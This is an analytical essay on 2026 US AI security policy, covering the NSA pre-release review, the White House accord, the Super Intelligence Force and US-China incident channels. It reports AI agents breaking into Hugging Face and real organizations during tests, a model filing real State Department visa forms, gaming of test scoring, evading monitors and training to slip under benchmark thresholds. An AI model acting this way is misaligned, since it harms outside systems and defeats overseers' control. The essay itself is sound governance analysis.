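The order responded to models like Mythos, which could find flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could repair them. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Trump rejected that draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The final version allows 30 days. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the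 longer period, said companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases". Companies had already used the argument about racing China to oppose safety rules, and it now shortened a security review too.

### How the review works

An example helps explain the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Suppose a company plans to give a new model to some banks and utilities on October 1 and to the public a few weeks later.

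1. During development, the company may ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark.
3. The NSA's director decides whether the model passes the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others.
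4. If the model passes, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before the banks and utilities get it, so from September 1 at the earliest.
5. The company and the government choose together which outside partners get early access, so that operators of critical systems can repair their own weaknesses first.

The order has no further step in which officials could stop the release, and it states that nothing in this part authorizes compulsory licensing or preclearance. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still take part.

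A company can stay out of the program, but the NSA can still assess its model. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, points out that the company can't decline the label. The NSA shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn why its model received the label. The order attaches no duties to the label, though another agency could later treat it as a reason to act.

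Other parts of the order are purely defensive. They direct CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. They also direct the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can share the software flaws they find and distribute fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

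### What a hacking benchmark can miss

The benchmark measures a model's capabilities, not its tendencies. A model that hacks brilliantly but only when its user asks would get the label, while a misaligned model that is mediocre at hacking but falsifies its work when a task is hard would not.

Hacking ability still matters to people who worry about misalignment, because an agent trying to get around a restriction can do much more damage if it can break into a server. The benchmark therefore probably picks out many of the models whose misbehavior would be worst, but it doesn't measure how likely that misbehavior is. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, toward protecting AI from outside threats. It adds that the review could miss dangers if major developers don't take part, if officials define covered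 models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on the government's own use of AI. It directs the national security agencies to get the most advanced models and to make sure the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An alignment researcher would want the same qualities. However, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that officials may also regard a model that refuses an order as hard to steer. The memorandum could support either research on deception or pressure on companies to remove refusals.

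### The suspension of Anthropic's models

That June the government also used a compulsory power, an export control order that made Anthropic suspend foreign access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. It lifted the suspension after nineteen days. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls this a "shutdown" of Anthropic's frontier models. The Congressional Research Service writes that the administration required the company to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, without saying that this applied only to foreigners. The accounts may differ because a company that cannot check every user's nationality might have to cut off everyone to be sure of complying.

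OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that summer to a limited group of approved organizations for two weeks before opening it more widely. De Mooy notes that nobody has published the criteria for choosing those organizations. She thinks the process depended on government pressure and on companies judging that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

The suspension makes the order's "voluntary" review less voluntary in practice, because a company that considers declining knows that officials have already interrupted one competitor's business. Some safety advocates might welcome this, since it shows that the government can halt a frontier model within days if it is alarmed enough. But export law is a poor tool for misalignment, because it governs who may have a technology, and a model can misbehave on its developer's own servers without being exported.

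### The secret framework

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the review. They met the deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4 officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies at the White House. Smaller developers were unhappy that the rulebook was private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A small company that cannot read the threshold has more trouble planning a release than a large one whose executives attended the meeting.

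*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirms that the tests concern hacking. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the review would cover only the most advanced American models and exempt cheaper ones. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish results, or even say whether a company took part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

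The NSA's part may also be smaller in practice than the order suggests. It sets the threshold, but civilians seem to do much of the work. In October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department manages the reviews and had already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was testing unreleased models before the order.

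Semafor's columnist defended the secrecy on two grounds. He thought the science of testing was so immature that there was little to hide, and that the real purpose was to give the government early knowledge of what was coming, including offensive uses it would want to keep private. The second argument will not reassure anyone who fears that a review meant for defense will help an agency that also carries out attacks.

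The chip controls offer a better argument for keeping the benchmark secret, because Nvidia designed chips to get around their published limits. A developer who knew the exact benchmark could similarly train a model to score slightly under the threshold, or to do badly on the tested skills but well on similar ones.

As a partial answer, De Mooy proposes a public threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review, while the tests stay secret. Export rules have long published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stay classified. A company could still try to stay under the public threshold, but it could not train its model on the tests.

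Critics have also sued federal agencies, as Hale (2026) reported in September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The lawsuit came amid allegations that the framework might hide corruption and manipulation of AI systems. The allegations are unproven, but the framework's secrecy makes them hard to disprove. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

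### Attacks without an attacker

Meanwhile, AI agents were breaking into computers that nobody had told them to attack. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during a company test of their hacking skill. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests it had set up wrongly.

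In the next case, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) puts the total at 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

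Executive Order 14409 was a poor fit for these events. Its criminal provision directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, but the main federal hacking law it cites mostly punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, and the engineers had not intended a break-in. The 30-day review before release would also have missed these incidents, even if it had covered every model, because they all happened earlier, while companies were training or testing their models.

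### The White House accord

Trump first responded to the incidents with a voluntary agreement. On September 29, he and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

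The accord addresses misalignment much more directly than the June order does. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and prevent the models from getting into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems reported. None of these measures requires a company to have an enemy in mind.

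The accord's weakness is that it has no common auditor or test method, and each company hires its own examiner. Rif Saurous of METR told California's senate in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies to get more work. Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who now heads the federal personnel office, told Axios that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, presumably because directors who hide a bad report from investors risk being sued. That risk gives companies more reason to act on dangers to their shareholders than on harm to everyone else.

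Officials met the companies again on December 3 and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31 each company is to have an internal team, an external auditor and an announced process for its controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have its board committee meet.

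At the same meeting, participants repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Outsiders would need to see the evidence behind this assessment to judge it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not have to accept claims about AI entirely on faith in institutions.

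### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, days after meeting the companies' leaders (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. DiMolfetta observes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) that an official whose job is to coordinate spy agencies now runs broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton's vice chairs are Kupor, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic.

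The Force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days from then to make its recommendations, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, so they are due in February 2027. It also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third topic puts the behavior of AI systems on the agenda of a group led by an intelligence chief, whose own agencies had hardly covered it in their annual threat assessments. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that David Sacks, who had opposed the 90-day review, will lead the council's study.

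The visa applications were the Force's first case. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its leaders telling companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. Clayton then told an interviewer that the government had to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk (2026) reports that the Force was considering mandatory incident reports. But the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The day after that meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for companies handling incidents during training.

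Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is designing the system through which companies will warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A company that has to describe its model's worst behavior to him may worry about how he will use the report. Aviation investigators get pilots to admit mistakes partly by promising that honest reports will not ruin them, but the Force has announced no such protection.

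Clayton's most useful statement may be "if your product does that, you are responsible," which he said about AI systems that hack websites. Under that rule, responsibility follows from what the product did, so an official does not need to find an enemy or work out why the model did it. California's attorney general made a similar argument in November, when he sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for its agents' attacks. Clayton has said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the rules, but neither had announced a case over the incidents by early December.

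The Justice Department created its own task force in a memo dated October 13 and announced it on November 5. According to National Law Review (2026), the memo targets misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in "fraud or other unlawful conduct". The memo also says the task force is meant to protect American leadership in AI. Prosecutors need a defendant, so they naturally look for people who misuse a system. The reference to companies leaves room for a case against a developer, but the memo does not list agents acting on their own among its targets, even though it was written during a scandal about such behavior.

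### California and the new Congress

On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a panel of experts he had convened after the attacks (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). The recommendations show how a civilian government might respond to the same incidents.

| | Federal arrangements, December 2026 | California panel's proposals |
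|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous system | No general power; an export control order in June | State officials could order a shutdown if the company refuses to act |
| Choosing auditors | Each company hires its own | The state licenses auditors and might assign them |
| Reporting incidents | Officials demand immediate notice; Michael is designing the process | Critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days under current rules |
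| AI that designs AI | No limit | The state could limit it, and companies would disclose the computing power they use for it |

The proposals are not law, and Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, gains from contrasting himself with Trump. A state also lacks the NSA's knowledge of hacking. But the panel, whose members include a former White House science official and a Stanford scholar of technology policy, began with the problem of AI systems that companies fail to contain, and justified all its measures without invoking a foreign adversary. California's legislators could introduce bills from December 7.

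The midterm elections in November may change federal policy more. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voters' anger. With those numbers, an AI bill that all Democrats supported would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding Trump's veto would be much harder, since it would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republicans in the House.

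Wiblin expects the easiest votes to be on theft of model weights, export controls and chip smuggling. Safety advocates and China hawks already agree on these subjects. He is less sure about protecting whistleblowers and making companies report incidents to Congress, but thinks there may be large majorities for both. The elections had not changed any rule by early December, since the new Congress does not meet until January. Democrats will then be able to use its committees to demand the secret framework without Trump's signature.

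### What the advocates gained

Safety advocates had long wanted governments to examine models before release, and in 2026 the government examined the best models of three leading companies. NIST already had testing agreements with companies, and those too had no provision for publishing the results. The order added the NSA's benchmark and the attention of the White House. Unlike Biden's 2023 order, it imposes no duty to report, but a president could revoke it just as quickly.

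It is hard to know how much the advocates' access contributed. Anthropic's caution over Mythos probably made the danger credible, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pushed for some oversight from inside the administration. But the NSA had its own reasons to want an early look at the best hacking tools, and might have asked for one even if no one had raised safety concerns. The agents' break-ins did more than lobbying to bring about the accord and the Force.

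Officials' discretion could work in the advocates' favor. The people who run the review could add a test for deception within a month, without asking Congress, and a persuasive expert with a clearance might get them to do it. But they could drop the test a month later, and an expert who objected could not legally tell the public. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb faced the same restriction.

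Secrecy would do the most damage if it covered incident reports. Nearly everything outsiders know about agents acting against instructions in 2026 comes from accounts that companies, METR and the British institute chose to publish. If Michael's system replaces those accounts with confidential notices to the Pentagon, researchers trying to prevent misaligned behavior will know less about it, even though officials will know more. The Force could avoid this by requiring companies to publish each report with only the exploitable details removed.

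## Security channels between the United States and China

An AI agent that escapes from a company's test can break into a computer in any country. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether the breach was an accident or an American attack. The two governments have talked about AI risks on and off since 2024, while Washington restricted China's access to chips. If security framing makes cooperation with China harder, the effect should be visible in these talks.

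### From Geneva to the September summit

In November 2023, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the first talks on AI between their governments, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) records no decisions and no joint statement, although both governments said they were satisfied with the meeting. According to Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2024), Yang Tao of the Chinese Foreign Ministry chaired it with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. The Chinese side complained in Geneva about American restrictions on AI, but it was willing to meet Chhabra, who belonged to the small group that had begun the push for chip controls in 2021.

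In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). The promise probably required little of them, since neither government was known to be planning to let a computer launch its missiles, and it came with no inspections. Still, both leaders endorsed a limit on the military use of AI, which national security officials had prepared.

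No second round of the Geneva talks took place before Biden left office. The two governments returned to the subject when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep the most capable models away from nonstate actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue.

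Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in New York in September, as part of their trade negotiations. The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced the session, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) says it took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Days later Xi came to Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel between them for reporting AI incidents. They described the agreement differently, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) show.

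| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, as stated after the November summit | People take part in any military decision; no autonomous major military action | AI remains under human control |

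The White House said that the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry did not contradict this, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", but it continued to write "artificial intelligence", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The disagreement over terms caused no delay, but it may cause confusion later. American officials now use "super intelligence" even for ordinary chatbots, while researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, which raise the most serious questions about control.

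The incident channel is the most concrete result, but its rules remained publicly unclear. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

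### The military channel

The two militaries have a separate working group on crisis communication and prevention, which met in Washington on November 2 and 3. In September they had agreed to finish a memorandum on the subject "as soon as possible". Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls the November meeting the group's fourth. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a report in the South China Morning Post, calls it the first, apparently because it was the first since the September agreement. The Pentagon said participants discussed additional channels for managing crises and ways to exchange information quickly. It gave no details of any agreement, and neither account mentions AI.

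The military group may matter more in an AI emergency than the AI dialogue itself. War on the Rocks reports that in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. Officers who receive a false warning need to reach their counterparts within minutes, and a call that begins at the Treasury would take longer.

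Military channels have also been the first to close in political disputes. Beijing suspended one hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards. In July 2024 China broke off nuclear arms control talks over US weapons sales to Taiwan. These interruptions are some of the better evidence against blaming AI policy for the weakness of security cooperation, since both were about Taiwan and the first came two months before the chip controls.

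### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, although Washington had tightened its chip rules three days earlier. The next day Bessent described an agreement between them to CNBC. People would have a part in every military decision made by AI, and no AI system would carry out major military actions by itself. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he presented this as one of the trip's main achievements.

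The Chinese version was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that Beijing did not mention limits on military systems. It also asks what counts as human involvement. Two very different policies would fit Bessent's words. A general might approve an operation once and leave software to choose hundreds of targets, or an officer might have to confirm each strike.

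VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the military pledge. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通* lists the American commerce and Treasury secretaries and the Chinese ministers of finance and foreign affairs among the officials attending, but neither country's defense minister. So the evidence for a promise about military operations is a television interview with a finance official. The 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons, but its content is not in doubt.

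That week, Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety reasons and would work on sensible rules together. He may have meant that two governments could agree on rules without an international body, though he did not say so.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed November 27 as the date of the promised session, with preparations again under the trade mechanism. On November 24, eight days after the new chip rule, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. It is not established whether the session took place or what it produced, so the September session is the only one under Trump that counts as firm evidence.

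### Confidence-building measures

War on the Rocks classifies the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental conflict. Such measures usually have no inspectors or penalties. They do not limit what either side may build, and a government can easily abandon them. For example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement in 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

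The best-known example of a security channel between rival powers is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline carried typed messages, and American presidents used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from misreading American actions. It led in 1987 to permanent centers in both capitals for reducing nuclear risks. In 2013 the two governments extended the centers' work to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The channel adapted to a new technology, but as in 2016, the government on the other end may be the one causing the problem.

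The United States also gave the Soviet Union information meant to make Soviet weapons safer. A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, and that December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech. American officials hoped that Moscow would copy the idea, because a Soviet officer who fired without orders could start a war that neither government wanted. They could share the principle without revealing the circuits. The Soviet Union developed its own locks, but it is unclear how much they drew on the American disclosures.

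A comparable gift in AI might be a method for detecting an agent that is trying to leave its test environment. An American company would be safer if Chinese developers used it too, since an escaped agent may not stay in one country. But a developer who can control an agent better can give it more valuable work, whereas a lock did not make a bomb more powerful. Some safety techniques would therefore help a rival compete, and a China hawk could reasonably object to sharing them.

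### What an AI hotline would need

A company would learn of an AI incident before its government did, and perhaps days after it happened. This differs from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and each government knew where its own missiles were. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the two powers are trying to put guardrails around AI without the bureaucracy needed to draft and carry out agreements. In late 2026, Emil Michael of the Pentagon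 was still designing the US reporting system that such a channel would depend on.

The receiving government also has to believe the warning. Suppose Chinese officials think that one in five break-ins from American servers is an accident, and that Washington would send a warning after 90% of accidents. If Washington never lied, every warning would identify an accident. If it also sent false warnings after one in ten deliberate operations, a warning would raise the probability of an accident from 20% to only about 69%. If it did so after half of them, the figure would be about 31%, and the warning would be nearly worthless. The NSA reportedly wants to use Mythos to get into Chinese networks, so Beijing has grounds for suspicion. An incident channel would last longer if both governments kept their intelligence agencies from using it as cover, but neither could check that the other had done so.

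### Topics that rivals can discuss safely

In their 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues ask whether working together on a topic would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. The two areas they identify as suitable candidates are verification (ways to check what another developer is doing with its AI systems) and shared protocols (such as agreed procedures for testing a model or handling an incident).

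By the same criteria, a joint test of whether models help with biological weapons looks much riskier, because the questions and correct answers would be useful to a weapons program. Bessent's plans are mostly safer. In a speech on November 10, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. They could compare procedures without handing over any test material. He did not mention verification, which confidence-building measures lack and a stronger agreement would need.

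Unofficial meetings have explored the subject in more depth than the governments have. CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, began working with the Brookings Institution in October 2019, according to its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading computer scientists from China and the West. In March 2024 its participants, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. Most concerned a system's own conduct, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power and deceiving its developers.

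CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes a round in Dubai in November 2025, where more than 30 people, including the former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl, discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers. They worked through scenarios and compared what each side meant by "loss of control". This comparison matters because two governments that define the term differently cannot agree on when to report a loss of control. Kahl's presence also suggests that people with a career in defense can take up the subject when the meeting is about it. However, none of the participants could commit a government, and Chinese academics have limited freedom to depart from official positions.

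### What security officials can deliver

Supporters of the partnership argue that only security officials can make such agreements and keep them. This is plainly right for some promises. Scientists cannot promise on the military's behalf that no major attack will begin without a person's decision. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network, it is officials at the NSA and Cyber Command who can say with confidence that it was not a US government operation.

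The rest of the argument is weaker. The AI dialogue survived the quarrel over chips partly because the Treasury and the trade negotiators have run it since September, and both governments badly wanted the trade talks to continue. Bessent is also involved in security policy. His department helped write the November chip rule, and he still expected to hold the AI talks that month. Chris McGuire, who worked on the first chip controls with Chhabra, also defends dialogue. He told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that it could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, although he thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

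These cases contradict the strongest version of the critics' claim. Officials who describe AI as a contest with China have repeatedly agreed to talk to China about AI, and Chinese officials who call the controls coercion have repeatedly attended. The evidence better fits a weaker version, that the contest leaves the talks with little substance. McGuire himself says that competition complicates cooperation, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. But the talks might have had just as little substance without the American security framing, since China has its own reasons for secrecy and has wanted to lead in AI since 2017.

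### What they leave alone

Accidents and misuse are suitable topics for these officials because both countries lose from them. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent's possible topics include autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to nonstate actors. The first topic is misalignment, but the channel deals with it only after an agent has done something alarming. The channel can prevent a war over that event, but it doesn't make the next model less likely to cause another incident.

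The agenda does not cover how fast either country builds more capable systems. Bessent said that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Three days after the Shenzhen meeting, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the pace of development. VOA quotes him as finding it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control of systems a thousand times more capable than people. The promises the two governments have made do not rule out building such systems.

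A treaty could in principle limit the pace of AI development, but arms control negotiators interviewed in 2026 by Gladstone AI, the Harris brothers' company, doubted that one was feasible. War on the Rocks gives several reasons for similar pessimism. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, cheating on AI would be hard to detect, and governments that do not know how valuable the technology will become are reluctant to accept limits on it. Inspectors can count warheads, yet Trump said after Shenzhen that it was very difficult to get a country with 4,000 of them to give up half. These are good reasons not to expect a treaty soon, but weaker reasons to leave the pace of development off the agenda, because the negotiators gained their experience with weapons that nobody expected to escape their owners' control.

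Beijing has its own objections to how Washington frames the talks. Its Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, which would give China's partners in the developing world a say. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the race, and expected more restrictions to follow. Beijing may also see the American emphasis on nonstate actors as self-serving. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so a rule that kept capable models from nonstate actors would restrict them more than it would restrict OpenAI. China may mean something slightly different from safety researchers by keeping AI "under human control" because, as War on the Rocks notes, Beijing also sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the Party.

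American officials could meet some of these objections without giving up any chip controls, for instance by reporting the results of the talks to the United Nations or by accepting the same release rules for American companies as they ask of Chinese ones. Gilad Abiri suggests in Caixin that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Such agreed duties would slow both countries' companies by similar amounts, without anyone having to negotiate over who is ahead.

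## Choosing partners within the national security state

The national security community is made up of many bodies, which differ in their missions, their secrecy and how long their interest in AI lasts. The State Department and the White House led the first AI talks with China in 2024, but by September 2026 the Treasury was leading the talks. An advocate who had spent two years persuading diplomats to take loss of control seriously would have had to start again with trade negotiators.

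### Eight possible partners

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is the obvious partner for safety advocates. The Trump administration renamed it again in the autumn of 2026, and it is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The table compares it with seven other kinds of partner. The defense research agencies are the Pentagon's DARPA and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. Both pay universities and companies to work on hard technical problems.

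| Partner | Mission | Secrecy | Overseers | Could it treat misalignment as its own problem? | AI work after changes of leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Defensive; also promotes US industry | Most evaluations unpublished | Commerce Department; Congress | Yes, though it is not a stated priority | Survived two renamings; lost its directors |
| NSA | Defensive and offensive | Nearly everything | Pentagon; intelligence committees | In part, since October 2026 | Grew under Trump |
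| National Nuclear Security Administration | Maintains the nuclear arsenal; tests AI defensively | High | Energy Department; armed services committees | Only where nuclear weapons are involved | Tests begun under Biden continued under Trump |
| Defense research agencies | Either, depending on the project | Varies by project | Pentagon or intelligence director; Congress | Yes, as a research topic | No good case to judge by |
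| CISA | Defensive | Low to moderate | Homeland Security; its committees in both houses | Mainly when an agent breaks into computers | Lost a third of its staff, then began rehiring |
| State Department arms control staff | Diplomatic | Moderate | Secretary of state; foreign affairs committees | Yes; it commissioned the Gladstone report | Treasury now leads the China talks |
| Congressional committees | Oversight and lawmaking | Low, except on intelligence | Voters | Yes, if members choose | Priorities change with the majority |
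| Security think tanks | Research and advice | Low, apart from classified contracts | Boards and funders | Yes; RAND has done so | Staff move in and out of government |

Some of these entries are based on very little evidence. The State Department entry draws on one commissioned report and one round of talks, and the research agencies hardly appear in the AI cases.

### A definition without an enemy

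Even an agency whose job is to monitor adversaries can describe a danger that involves no adversary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. The definition therefore covers an agent that switches off its own monitor because monitoring slows it down, but not one that obeys an order a hacker hid in an email. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the contrast with ordinary cyber incidents, in which the computer system is the target of the harm and not its source.

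Under this definition, cheating by the coding model described earlier would count as a control incident partly because no foreign plot was behind it, so somebody would have a reason to keep working on the case.

The practices are voluntary, and co-writing a document requires little of an agency. NIST may go further. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering permanent guidance with a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The number of people the NSA assigns to study deceptive models would be better evidence of its interest, but the agency does not publish that figure.

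### Which agencies kept their strength

CAISI is probably the agency best prepared to study misalignment, but it is small and unstable. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration fired one director within days of hiring him in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move there. Some people expect this to bring the center more attention and money, while others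 fear that the White House will soften the center's findings to please the industry.

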